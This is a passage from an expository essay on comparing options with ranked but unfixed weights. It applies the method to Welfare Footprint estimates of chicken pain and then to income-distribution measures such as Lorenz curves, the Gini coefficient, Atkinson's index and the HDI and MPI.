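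The other reform replaces fast-growing breeds of meat chicken, which reach a slaughter weight of 2.5 kilograms in 42 days, with slower-growing breeds that take about 56. Critics worried that a longer life would mean more time in pain. In *The Better Chicken Commitment*, named after a set of standards that includes slower growth, the institute estimates that each slower-growing bird avoids 25 seconds of Excruciating, 33 hours of Disabling and 79 hours of Hurtful pain. But *Improving hen welfare* lists 15 additional hours of Annoying pain. Our World in Data suggests in *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* that this is because all chickens have long stretches of minor discomfort and these birds live two weeks longer.

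Slower growth therefore does not dominate fast growth. Someone could prefer the fast-growing breeds by giving all the weight to Annoying pain. That would be odd, because it treats an hour of mild discomfort as worse than an hour of agony. A method that uses the order of the intensities can exclude that weighting.

### Sweeping the exchange rate

Suppose that, for the same amount of money, intervention A prevents 6 hours of high-intensity pain and 2 hours of low-intensity pain, while intervention B prevents 4 hours of high-intensity and 5 of low-intensity pain. Both are on the Pareto front because A prevents more high-intensity pain and B prevents more low-intensity pain.

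Let r be the number of low-intensity hours that are as bad as one high-intensity hour. Measured in low-intensity hours, A prevents 6r + 2 and B prevents 4r + 5, so A's effectiveness relative to B's is

(6r + 2) / (4r + 5).

If an hour of high-intensity pain is at least as bad as an hour of low-intensity pain, r is at least 1. At r = 1 the ratio is 8/9, or 89 per cent. As r grows, low-intensity hours matter less, and the ratio approaches 6/4, or 150 per cent. It rises throughout because its slope, 22/(4r + 5)², is always positive. The two interventions tie when 6r + 2 = 4r + 5, at r = 1.5.

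If a charity knows only that r is at least 1, it can conclude that A is between 11 per cent less effective and 50 per cent more effective than B. It should prefer B only if it thinks a high-intensity hour is less than 1.5 times as bad as a low-intensity hour.

The answer is less clear if both interventions prevent ten times as much low-intensity pain, so that A's profile is (6, 20) and B's is (4, 50). The range widens to 48–150 per cent, and the interventions now tie at r = 15.

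| Exchange rate (r) | 1 | 1.5 | 8 | 15 | 19 | 94 | 496 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) relative to (4, 5) | 89% | 100% | 135% | 142% | 143% | 149% | 150% | 150% |
| (6, 20) relative to (4, 50) | 48% | 52% | 83% | 100% | 106% | 137% | 147% | 150% |

An estimate of r can narrow the range. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, three of the framework's researchers, suggest in *Short agony or long ache* that an hour of Disabling pain might be 94 to 496 times as bad as an hour of Annoying pain. If those are the two intensities in the example, A is between 148.6 and 149.7 per cent as effective as B in the first case. The exact value of r then hardly matters, and the charity's time is better spent checking the costs, since A would lose its lead if it cost 50 per cent more than expected. In the second case the range is 137 to 147 per cent, so A is better there too.

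The figures of 94 and 496 come from a study in which people who had cancer or were recovering from surgery described their pain using eight categories. Curves fitted to how bad each category was rose with the category's number to the power of 2.14 for cancer pain and 2.99 for pain after surgery. The highest category came out 94 times as bad as the lowest for cancer pain and 496 times as bad for pain after surgery. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton treated the highest category as Disabling and the lowest as Annoying.

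In a reply to *Short agony or long ache*, a reader pointed out that the study's lowest category was "none". Annoying pain seems closer to the third category, "weak". The ratio is then (8/3) to the power of 2.14 or 2.99, which is about 8 or 19. A still wins the first comparison easily, at 135 to 143 per cent, but the second no longer has a clear winner, because its range runs from 83 to 106 per cent. The word chosen from a patient's questionnaire to match "Annoying" can therefore determine which intervention looks better.

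### Ranked weights and running totals

With four intensities there are three exchange rates to vary, and trying them one at a time would be slow. There is a quicker test that uses only the order. List the criteria from the most important to the least, and let an option's *running totals* be its first score, the sum of its first two, the sum of its first three, and so on. *One option is at least as good as another under every ranked weighting exactly when none of its running totals is lower.*

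To see why, let d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄ be the differences between the two options' scores, starting with Excruciating pain, and let the weights satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ w₄ ≥ 0. The difference between the weighted sums can be rearranged as

(w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + (w₃ − w₄)(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) + w₄(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄).

The brackets containing d are the differences between the running totals. They are multiplied only by non-negative numbers, because the weights are in descending order, so the sum cannot be negative if no running total is lower. Conversely, the weightings (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) all respect the order, and each gives one of the running totals as the score, so an option with a lower running total loses under the corresponding weighting. The same argument works for any number of criteria, and economists use running totals of incomes in a similar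 way.

The test can discard options that dominance does not rule out. Neither A nor B dominates an intervention with profile (5, 2.5), but its running totals of 5 and 7.5 are both below A's 6 and 8, so no ranked weighting makes it the best choice. A and B both survive because B's running totals are 4 and 9, the first lower than A's and the second higher.

Pain suits this test unusually well because all four criteria are measured in hours, and it follows from the definitions that an hour of Disabling pain is worse than an hour of Hurtful pain. When criteria have different units, as noise and price do, saying that one matters more has no clear meaning until someone specifies how many decibels are being compared with how many euros.

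For slower-growing chickens, the running totals of pain avoided are 25 seconds, 33 hours, 112 hours and 97 hours. All are positive, so on the central estimates the reform is an improvement under every ranked weighting, even though it adds Annoying pain.

The institute's uncertainty intervals weaken this conclusion. The estimated reduction ranges from 5 to 45 seconds for Excruciating pain and from 13 to 53 hours for Disabling pain. For Hurtful pain, the interval runs from an increase of 99 hours to a reduction of 260 hours. If the worst end of each interval were true, the third and fourth running totals would be negative. The reform would then be an improvement only if an hour of Disabling pain were at least eight or nine times as bad as an hour of Hurtful pain, depending on how much Annoying pain counts. This scenario requires the worst value for all three estimates, and the institute expects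 the true benefits to be larger than its figures because it left out several diseases that are more common in fast-growing birds.

The result for cage-free housing depends less on the weights than on whether researchers classify distress from behavioural deprivation, such as having no nest, as Disabling pain. The Welfare Footprint Institute attributes about 324 hours of Disabling pain per caged hen to this deprivation, which is more than the whole 275-hour advantage of aviaries. Aviary hens also have serious problems, including about 103 hours of Disabling pain from broken keel bones. Compared with furnished cages, which have nests, the reported gains from aviaries are only in Hurtful and Annoying pain.

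If a critic reclassifies those 324 hours as Hurtful, and aviaries cause no such deprivation, moving to an aviary would add about 49 hours of Disabling pain and remove about 2,637 hours of Hurtful pain. Aviaries would no longer dominate cages or pass the running-total test. They would still be better unless an hour of Disabling pain were more than 54 times as bad as an hour of Hurtful pain. The institute's newer project, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, covers a wider range of practices and may provide revised figures.

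### How much better one reform is

Running totals also show *how much* better one option can be than another. In the two-intensity sweep, it was enough to check the ends of the range, r = 1 and r growing without limit, because the ratio moved steadily between them. A similar shortcut works with any number of criteria.

A weight set bounded by straight edges or flat faces has corners, and every weighting in it is a mixture of the corner weightings. Suppose a weighting w mixes the corners v₁, v₂ and so on in shares t₁, t₂ and so on, which are non-negative and add up to 1. Let a(w) and b(w) be the weighted sums of two options, with b positive at every corner. Each weighted sum at w is the same mixture of its values at the corners, so

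a(w)/b(w) = [t₁a(v₁) + t₂a(v₂) + …] / b(w) = s₁ × a(v₁)/b(v₁) + s₂ × a(v₂)/b(v₂) + …,

where s₁ = t₁b(v₁)/b(w), s₂ = t₂b(v₂)/b(w), and so on. These new shares are also non-negative and add up to 1. The ratio at w is therefore an average of the ratios at the corners, and it can be neither higher than the highest of them nor lower than the lowest.

The corners of the ranked weight set are the weightings used above, (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and so on, each divided by its sum so that the weights add up to 1. This division cancels out in a ratio, so dividing one option's running totals by the other's gives the full range of the ratio between them. The two reforms compare as follows, in hours of pain avoided per bird.

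| Intensity | Aviary: hours | Aviary: running total | Slower growth: hours | Slower growth: running total | Ratio of running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1.4 |
| Disabling | 275 | 275 | 33 | 33 | 8.3 |
| Hurtful | 2,313 | 2,588 | 79 | 112 | 23 |
| Annoying | 4,645 | 7,233 | −15 | 97 | 75 |

Moving one hen to an aviary prevents between 1.4 and 75 times as much pain as switching one meat chicken to a slower-growing breed, provided that worse pain never gets less weight than milder pain. The difference is partly because laying hens live much longer. If a charity could help more than 75 times as many meat chickens as hens for the same money, it would prevent more pain by working on slower growth, whatever the exact weights. If it could help fewer than 1.4 times as many, it would prevent more by moving hens to aviaries. Between those figures,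 the answer depends on the weights. The lower limit could easily change because it depends on a few seconds of Excruciating pain.

These figures are per bird, and a reform can also change the number of birds. A study described in Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens* modelled a switch to slow-growing breeds with demand for meat held constant. In its scenario for American meat cuts, Disabling pain fell by 75 per cent and Excruciating pain by 91 per cent, but the number of birds rose by 48 per cent and their total time on farms by 69 per cent. If those falls are per bird, total Disabling pain still drops by 63 per cent, since 0.25 × 1.48 is 0.37. Milder pain falls less per bird, so the extra birds could cancel that reduction. An analyst should therefore apply the running-total test to hours per kilogram of meat as well as hours per bird.

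### Three ways to pick one option

Neither A nor B wins under every ranked weighting, so a charity that must fund one of them needs a further rule.

*Relatively robust decisions* guard against a bad result under any weighting. An option's ratio at a given weighting is its weighted sum divided by the highest weighted sum available. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* proposes choosing the option whose lowest ratio is highest, and breaking ties in favour of undominated options. An option's lowest ratio always occurs at a corner of the weight set, because the lowest ratio of its weighted sum to each rival's does.

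If the weights are completely open, the corners put all the weight on one intensity. A prevents the most high-intensity pain but only 2/5 as much low-intensity pain as B, so its worst ratio is 0.40. B prevents 4/6 as much high-intensity pain as A, so its worst ratio is 0.67, and B wins. If high-intensity pain must count at least as much as low-intensity pain, equal weights replace the corner that counts only low-intensity pain. A's worst ratio rises to 8/9, or 0.89, while B's stays at 0.67, so A wins. B won with open weights because it protects the charity against the view that only low-intensity pain matters, which nobody holds.

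Another approach is to calculate the share of weightings under which each option wins. Let w be the weight on high-intensity pain and 1 − w the weight on low-intensity pain. Option A wins when w is above 0.6, which covers 40 per cent of all weightings and 80 per cent of those that give more weight to high-intensity pain (w from 0.5 to 1). With more criteria, a computer draws thousands of weightings at random and counts the wins. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) uses this method for groups whose members give only rankings, and also counts how often an option is nearly the best.

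The third approach uses the formulas in Danielson's survey to turn a ranking of the criteria into *surrogate weights*. For four criteria, the *rank sum* formula assigns 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the *rank reciprocal* formula assigns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Dividing each set by its total makes the weights add up to 1. The *rank order centroid* is the average of all the weightings that fit the ranking, and it gives the criterion in place i out of n a weight of (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)/n. For two criteria, the centroid weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so A scores 5 and B scores 4.25.

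The three methods agree in the example, both before and after the low-intensity hours are multiplied by ten.

| Method | A (6, 2) and B (4, 5), all weights | The same, ranked weights | A (6, 20) and B (4, 50), ranked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio | 0.40 and **0.67** | **0.89** and 0.67 | 0.48 and **0.67** |
| Share of weightings won | 40% and **60%** | **80%** and 20% | 12.5% and **87.5%** |
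| Surrogate weights (equal if unranked, otherwise centroid) | 4 and **4.5** | **5** and 4.25 | 9.5 and **15.5** |

These methods can disagree. Suppose the options score (20, 0) and (18, 5), and the first criterion weighs at least as much as the second. The first option scores higher for 57 per cent of the possible weightings, and also with centroid weights, by 15 to 14.75. But its score can fall to 20/23, or 0.87, of the second option's, while the second's never falls below 18/20, or 0.90, of the first's. The worst-case method therefore favours the second option, because it is based on how far an option can fall behind, regardless of how often that happens.

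One weakness of the worst-case ratio is that it depends on which other options are on the list. If the charity adds an intervention with profile (12, 0) to A and B and leaves the weights open, B's worst ratio falls to 4/12, or 0.33, while A's stays at 0.40. A now beats B, although neither has changed and the new option's worst ratio is zero. The ratio also needs a meaningful zero. "No pain prevented" provides one, but an intervention that increases some kinds of pain has negative scores. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* adds a constant to negative scores, and the choice of constant can change the winner. If the charity adds 10 to both low-intensity scores in the original example, A's worst ratio over all weights rises from 0.40 to 0.80, so A overtakes B.

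The shares depend on how one spreads out the possible weights. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* assumes an even spread over the weights themselves, which makes (6, 20) beat (4, 50) only one time in eight. That spread gives half of the ranked weightings an exchange rate below 3, and only about 2 per cent a rate above 100. But people who are unsure whether Disabling pain is ten times or a thousand times as bad as Annoying pain are thinking in multiples. If the charity spreads the exchange rate evenly by multiples between 1 and 1,000, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, then (6, 20) wins 61 per cent of the time. The share of weightings is a probability only for someone who accepts a particular spread, and the facts about pain are not enough to determine one.

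Surrogate weights have the same difficulty in a less visible form. For the four intensities they are as follows.

| Formula | Excruciating | Disabling | Hurtful | Annoying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Rank order centroid | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Even the centroid, the steepest of the three, makes Disabling pain only 4.3 times as bad as Annoying pain, while the lowest estimate from the patients' study was 8 times. The centroid also makes Excruciating pain, which the institute describes as pain at which many people would choose to die, less than twice as bad as Disabling pain. Its good results in simulations are little reason to trust it here, because those simulations drew the true weights evenly from the ranked set.

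The worst-case ratio is the easiest of the three to defend for ranked intensities, because it needs no assumption about which weightings are likely. But it still gives the view that all four intensities are equally bad the same standing as any other, so a better lower limit on the exchange rates would improve it.

### Whether to estimate the weights

Some people who use the institute's figures want it to publish weights. In the discussion of *Short agony or long ache*, one reader argued that donors, campaigners and retailers need a sentence such as "this reform cuts suffering by about half". Four figures are hard to quote, and a rise in Annoying pain can make a good reform sound doubtful. The reader added that if the institute does not choose weights, less careful people will. As an example, the reader had made up weights for an online comment and believed that a serious cost-effectiveness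 estimate had later used them.

Studies of people also give some evidence of how pain intensities compare. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton cite one in which patients with back pain valued relief from severe pain twelve times as highly as relief from mild pain. In another, women in labour or just after it preferred 18 hours of pain at level 1 out of 10 to 2 hours at level 9, so for them an hour at level 9 was more than nine times as bad as an hour at level 1. In experiments with hot surfaces, people judged the worst pain to be 4,000 to 25,000 times as intense as the mildest.

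More recently, researchers led by Lancaster University caused mild pain in more than 300 volunteers and asked some of them how much money they would want to go through it again. Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* reports that the answers measured pain more reliably than the usual scale from 1 to 10. The institute's researchers have suggested a similar study of what people would pay to swap Disabling pain for Hurtful pain. That study would be harder to run, because inflicting Disabling pain would be unethical and people may misremember such pain from their past.

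The institute withholds weights mainly because these estimates differ so widely. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton say that the weights are orders of magnitude more uncertain than how common a problem is or how long it lasts. A weighted total would mostly reflect the weights, and critics in the industry could use the weights to dismiss the better-supported hours. A total also hides how suffering is distributed, since a few birds in agony and many in mild discomfort can produce the same number.

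The researchers also doubt that ratios measured in people apply to other species. This doubt is harder to reconcile with the rest of their framework, in which they provisionally treat an hour of Excruciating pain as equally bad in a human and a shrimp, if shrimps can feel it. One reader replied that if the other intensities are also the same for every species, the ratios between them must be the same too. The intensity that a given injury causes might still vary between species.

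The institute sometimes adds hours of different intensities together anyway. It reports Disabling and Excruciating hours as a single total of "intense pain", which gives those two intensities equal weight and the others none. Sentient Media reported the findings of a 2025 paper by the institute and its partners, *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare with other food system priorities*, as 15 to 100 hours of suffering prevented per chicken for about $1 more per kilogram of meat. Such sums are easy to quote, and each sum of the top categories is one of the four running totals. But a single total can hide the fact that another total ranks the reforms differently. Publishing all four would let readers compare reforms under every ranked weighting.

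The clearest such conflict is between poor stunning at slaughter and lameness in chickens. Many plants stun chickens in an electrified water bath before slaughter, and some use settings that damage the meat less but often fail to knock the birds out. By the Welfare Footprint Institute's estimates, this causes the average bird 70 seconds of Excruciating pain and less than four minutes of Disabling and Hurtful pain. Lameness in fast-growing chickens causes no Excruciating pain but about 54 hours of Disabling and 224 hours of Hurtful pain. Fixing the stunning ranks first when the running total includes only Excruciating pain, but far behind fixing lameness once Disabling pain is added, with or without Hurtful pain. Ranking the intensities therefore cannot settle which problem is worse.

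For such cases the institute works out the weights at which the decision would change and asks whether anyone could justify them. Suppose both reforms removed the whole problem for the same number of birds at the same cost. Better stunning would then be the better choice only if Excruciating pain were at least 2,800 times as bad as Disabling pain, ignoring Hurtful pain, or about 14,300 times as bad if Hurtful pain is as bad as Disabling pain. The institute leans towards tackling long-lasting problems unless there is evidence for ratios of this size. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton doubt that any of the patients studied was in Excruciating pain as the framework defines it, so that study cannot provide the evidence. Somebody who believes that no amount of milder pain can outweigh a minute of being scalded alive would choose better stunning whatever ratio was measured.

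## Comparing income distributions without fixing how much inequality matters

When a government compares two tax reforms, it can treat each person's income as a separate criterion. One reform then dominates the other only if it makes nobody worse off, which rarely happens in a country of millions. Two assumptions about the weights allow many more comparisons without specifying exactly how much one person's income counts relative to another's.

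The first assumption is that people are interchangeable. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara would have incomes of 6, 2 and 4 under one reform and 1, 5 and 3 under another. Ben prefers the second reform, so neither dominates person by person. Sorted from lowest to highest, the incomes are (2, 4, 6) under the first reform and (1, 3, 5) under the second, so the first is higher at every position. Economists call this *rank dominance*. It holds exactly when the first distribution does at least as well under every *welfare function* that adds up the same increasing function of each income.

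People can be treated as interchangeable only if the income figures reflect everything that gives one person a stronger claim than another. If Ben has four children and Ana has none, an income of 5 means something different for each of them. Statisticians usually adjust household incomes for family size first, which requires further judgements.

The second assumption is that an extra unit of income matters at least as much to a poorer person as to a richer one. A transfer from a richer person to a poorer one then never makes things worse, as long as the recipient does not end up richer than the giver. Economists call this the *principle of transfers*. The assumption ranks the weights, with the highest on the poorest person, much as the definitions of the four intensities ranked the weights for pain.

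### Atkinson's theorem

The *Lorenz curve* shows how income is distributed in a country. An analyst ranks people from poorest to richest and plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 per cent, the poorest 20 per cent and so on. The curve is a straight diagonal if everyone has the same income, and it falls further below that diagonal as incomes become more unequal.

In *On the measurement of inequality* (1970), the British economist Anthony Atkinson connected this curve to welfare. He showed that if two distributions have the same mean income, one has a Lorenz curve that is nowhere lower than the other's if and only if it does at least as well under every welfare function that adds up the same increasing, concave function of each income. A function is concave if each extra unit of income adds no more than the one before. As Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) explain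 in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, the function of each income represents a planner's view of how much incomes matter, so the theorem doesn't require anyone to measure happiness. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas a year before Atkinson.

The proof uses the running totals from the previous section. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the two lists of incomes, each in ascending order, and let u be the concave function. For each position i, let cᵢ be the average value of a unit of income between yᵢ and xᵢ, so that u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ) = cᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ). The difference in welfare is then

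c₁(x₁ − y₁) + c₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + cₙ(xₙ − yₙ).

Both lists run from lowest to highest income, and an extra unit of income is worth less at higher incomes, so c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ cₙ ≥ 0. Because these weights are ranked, the difference cannot be negative if each of x's running totals is at least as large as the corresponding total for y. When the means are equal, comparing running totals is the same as comparing Lorenz curves.

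Conversely, suppose the poorest k people have less in total under x than under y. Then a planner who counts each person's income only up to yₖ prefers y. Under y, the planner's total is the combined income of the poorest k plus yₖ for each of the others. Under x, the poorest k contribute less, and each of the others contributes at most yₖ. The planner still prefers y if income above yₖ gets a small enough positive weight, which makes the planner's function strictly increasing.

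Under the theorem, (2, 4, 6) ranks above (1, 5, 6), although the middle person does better in the second. The running totals are 2, 6 and 12 for the first distribution and 1, 6 and 12 for the second. As shares of all income, these are 17, 50 and 100 per cent for the first and 8, 50 and 100 per cent for the second. Moving one unit from the middle person to the poorest also turns the second distribution into the first.

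Comparing running totals does not decide between (3, 3, 6) and (2, 5, 5), whose totals are 3, 6, 12 and 2, 7, 12. The first distribution has the higher total after one person but the lower total after two. Someone who cares only about the poorest person prefers (3, 3, 6). Someone who wants to reduce the total shortfall below a poverty line of 5 prefers (2, 5, 5), where the shortfall is 3 instead of 4. Both views respect the principle of transfers.

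These two distributions differ from (2, 4, 6) by one transfer each. Moving a unit from the middle person to the poorest gives (3, 3, 6), and moving a unit from the richest to the middle person gives (2, 5, 5). In both cases the giver starts two units above the receiver. Kolm later proposed a *principle of diminishing transfers*, under which a transfer across a given gap matters more when the people involved are poorer. Anyone who accepts this further assumption about the weights will choose (3, 3, 6) without having to fix the weights, although the person concerned about the poverty line would reject the assumption.

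### How many countries the curves can rank

Lorenz curves often cross in practice. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, compared the curves for 12 countries around 1950, using data from the economist Simon Kuznets. The curves crossed in 50 of the 66 possible pairs, so the criterion could rank only the other 16. The curves for four of the countries include both pairs that cross and pairs that don't.

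| Share of income going to the | Britain | Sweden | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 20% | 5.4% | 3.2% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Poorest 40% | 16.7% | 12.8% | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| Poorest 60% | 33.3% | 29.1% | 28.5% | 21.2% |
| Poorest 80% | 55.5% | 53.4% | 44.5% | 38.6% |
| Poorest 90% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Poorest 95% | 79.1% | 79.9% | 66.5% | 63.0% |

Britain and India both had more equal distributions than Mexico. India and Sweden were not comparable, because India's poorest fifth had more than twice the share of Sweden's, but its richest 5 per cent also had a far larger share. Britain was ahead of Sweden at every point except the last, where it was 0.8 percentage points behind. A difference that small could be an error in the data, so some crossings may not mean much.

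These comparisons use shares of income, so they depend on a third assumption, that inequality stays the same when all incomes rise by the same proportion. Most economists accept this, but Dalton thought such a rise made inequality worse.

### When mean incomes differ

Comparing income shares can give perverse results when one country is richer. *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions* (Bellù and Liberati, 2005) uses the example of five people with incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If the third person's income rises to 11 and nobody else's changes, the old and new Lorenz curves cross, because the two poorest people now have a smaller share of a larger total. If the richest person's income instead falls to 13, the Lorenz curve rises, although one person has lost and nobody has gained.

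Anthony Shorrocks solved this problem in 1983 with the *generalised Lorenz curve*, which is the Lorenz curve multiplied by mean income. Its height at 40 per cent, for example, is the total income of the poorest 40 per cent divided by the number of people in the whole population. *One distribution's generalised curve is nowhere below another's exactly when the first distribution does at least as well as the second under every increasing, concave welfare function of the kind in Atkinson's theorem.* The proof above covers this result, because it used equal means only to turn running totals into shares. In the five-person example, the running totals are as follows.

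| Incomes | Running totals |
|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 3, 9, 18, 30, 45 |
| 3, 6, **11**, 12, 15 | 3, 9, 20, 32, 47 |
| 3, 6, 9, 12, **13** | 3, 9, 18, 30, 43 |

The raise now counts as an improvement and the loss as a deterioration. A country can never rank higher on this test if its mean income is lower, because its curve ends lower, or if its poorest people are poorer. So if one country has a higher mean income but its poorest people are poorer than the other's, the test doesn't rank the two.

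The generalised curve ranks far more pairs than the 16 out of 66 that Lorenz curves could rank for Kuznets's countries. Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* cites a study of two international data sets in which it ranked 82 to 84 per cent of pairs. But rank dominance, which makes no assumption about inequality, ranked 75 to 78 per cent of them, so most of the rankings came from one country being richer than the other at every position. Japan's distribution ranked above 16 others but was not comparable with nine.

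Adding a concern for the poor settles more comparisons when countries have similar mean incomes. Bishop, Formby and Smith (1993), in *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty*, compared ten western countries using tests that allow for sampling error. They could rank more than half of the pairs by rank dominance, and another 25 per cent by generalised Lorenz curves. When they compared only the lower part of each distribution, to study poverty, they could rank up to 98 per cent of pairs.

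### Single indices and the weights inside them

An index ranks every pair of countries by fixing the weights. The most familiar index, the *Gini coefficient*, is twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has all the income. Multiplying mean income by 1 minus the Gini gives a weighted sum of incomes in which each person's weight depends only on their income rank. For three people, from poorest to richest, the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. A dollar of the poorest person's income counts five times as much as a dollar of the richest person's, whether the richest has twice as much income or a thousand times as much.

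Under these weights (3, 3, 6) and (2, 5, 5) tie, with a Gini of 0.167 each, because moving a unit of income down one rank has the same value anywhere in the ranking. In a real population, most people have incomes near the middle, so a transfer across a given income gap passes more ranks there and changes the Gini more, as Atkinson pointed out in the 1970 paper. Few people who use the Gini would deliberately choose to give transfers in the middle this extra importance.

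Atkinson's own index makes the weights explicit. It starts from the *equally distributed equivalent income*, the income that, if everyone had it, would produce the same welfare as the actual distribution. The index is 1 minus the ratio of this income to the mean. A parameter θ represents aversion to inequality. The value of an extra unit of income to someone with income y is proportional to 1/y^θ. If one person has half the income of another, an extra unit is worth 1.4 times as much to the poorer person at θ = 0.5, twice as much at θ = 1 and four times as much at θ = 2. At θ = 1, the equivalent income for (2, 4, 6) is the geometric mean, 3.63. The mean is 4, so the index is 0.09, and a planner with this θ would give up 9 per cent of total income to have the rest shared equally.

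The choice of θ can reverse a comparison, as Schwartz and Winship's figures for India and Sweden show.

| Index (lower is more equal) | India | Sweden | India's rank among the 12 countries | Sweden's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.451 | 0.425 | 9 | 6 |
| Atkinson, θ = 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.156 | 10 (tied) | 6 |
| Atkinson, θ = 1 | 0.295 | 0.303 | 7 | 9 |
| Atkinson, θ = 2 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 3 | 11 |

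Although the ranks change a great deal, in 46 of the 66 pairs the same country is more equal at all three values of θ. An analyst who accepts Atkinson's formula and thinks that θ lies between 0.5 and 2 can therefore rank many more pairs than the 16 that Lorenz curves allow.

The extra 30 comparisons depend on the formula as well as on the range of θ. Every positive θ favours (3, 3, 6) over (2, 5, 5), because all of Atkinson's functions satisfy the principle of diminishing transfers. Trying every θ would wrongly suggest that everyone who dislikes inequality agrees about this pair.

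Some popular indices violate the principle of transfers. Schwartz and Winship imagine nine people with $1 each and a tenth with $1 million. If the millionaire gives half of the money to one of the others, the standard deviation of the logarithms of income rises from 1.80 to 2.28, which implies that inequality increased. Kuznets used this index alongside the Gini. The Gini showed less inequality in developed countries than in underdeveloped ones, while the standard deviation of logarithms showed about the same amount in both, so he concluded that development went with less inequality at the top of the distribution but not at the bottom.

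### Sen's defence of partial rankings

Amartya Sen argued in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) that an incomplete ranking of income distributions can be the right answer. People's idea of inequality combines several considerations, such as how badly off the poorest are and how much more the rich have than everyone else, and these can conflict. When they do, the idea may be too imprecise to justify a complete ranking. Sen suggested using several reasonable measures and ranking one distribution above another only when all the measures give that result.

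Sen had made a related argument in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), with the example of Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burned. Nero may have enjoyed himself, but the fire still reduced the total welfare of Romans. We can conclude this without an exact rate for comparing Nero's pleasure with other people's suffering, because every plausible rate gives the same answer. In other cases, leaving the rate open can make the ranking incomplete. This incompleteness comes from comparisons between people, so it can arise even if each person has complete preferences about their own life.

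Moore argues for an index because generalised Lorenz curves leave some of the most interesting pairs of distributions unranked and take little account of equality. The curves never contradict a ranking that goes by mean income and uses the Gini only to break ties. Partial rankings also cannot show how much more equal one country is than another, which a government needs to know when deciding whether a reform justifies its cost. Moore proposes an index with an adjustable parameter, like Atkinson's, that agrees with the generalised curves whenever they rank a pair. A reader can change the parameter to see which rankings depend on it.

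Moore's and Sen's proposals are more similar than they look, because an analyst who publishes an index for a range of parameter values also publishes a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons that hold throughout the range. They disagree about the remaining pairs, which Sen would leave unranked. Someone who must choose between the options in such a pair has to pick a parameter value and defend it.

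### Poverty and development on several dimensions

Income is only one part of how well people live, and adding other parts brings back the problem of how to weigh one good against another. It also matters whether the same people do badly on every measure. Suppose two countries each have two people, who score 1 or 3 on income and on health. In the first country their (income, health) scores are (1, 1) and (3, 3), and in the second they are (1, 3) and (3, 1). Both countries have the same distribution of income and the same distribution of health, but in the first, one person is badly off in both respects. If an extra unit of income matters more to people in poor health, the second country is better. Atkinson and François Bourguignon showed in 1982 how to extend Lorenz-type comparisons to such cases.

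The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP)'s *Human Development Index* (HDI) cannot reflect this difference, because it combines national averages of life expectancy, schooling and income. Since 2010 it has been the geometric mean of three scores, one for each. This formula implies how much income a year of life expectancy is worth, although UNDP does not state the amount. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 per head, one more year of life expectancy offsets a loss of about $58 of income per head. Where life expectancy is 80 and income is $50,000, it offsets a loss of about $5,200.

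Ravallion (2010), then head of research at the World Bank, criticised trade-offs of this kind in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*. He was replying to a defender of the index who considered it incorrect to calculate money values from it, but who accepted that the older formula was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion pointed out that this criticism of the older formula makes sense only if the trade-offs matter.

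One response is to test which comparisons depend on the weights. Dominance again ranks some pairs of countries whatever the weights. It would rank only a quarter of all pairs if the three scores were independent, but it ranks more because countries where people live long also tend to have good schools and high incomes. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) found in *Rank robustness of composite indices* that some HDI rankings are fully robust to changes in the weights and others are quite fragile.

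In a companion paper, Foster and colleagues start from the official weights and let them move part of the way, by a fraction e, towards any other weighting. The weight set grows from a single point at e = 0 to all possible weightings at e = 1. For an index that is a weighted sum, it is enough to check the corners of this set. Suppose one country leads by D at the official weights, and the other leads by G on its best dimension. The order can reverse only when e exceeds

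D / (D + G).

For example, suppose the first country is ahead by 0.12 on health and 0.06 on income but behind by 0.03 on schooling. With equal weights, D is 0.05 and G is 0.03, so the first country stays ahead until e reaches 0.625, when schooling has three quarters of the weight. If the first country is behind by 0.15 on schooling instead, D is only 0.01, and the order reverses once the weight on schooling exceeds 0.375, up from 0.333.

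The *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (MPI) is built up from individual households, and UNDP (2025) reports it for 109 developing countries. It uses ten indicators of deprivation in health, education and living standards, and each of these three dimensions has a third of the weight. UNDP's *Technical Note* (2025) defines a person's deprivation score as the sum of the weights on the indicators in which that person is deprived, and counts the person as poor if the score is at least one third. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score. If 20 per cent of people are poor and their average score is 0.45, the index is 0.09.

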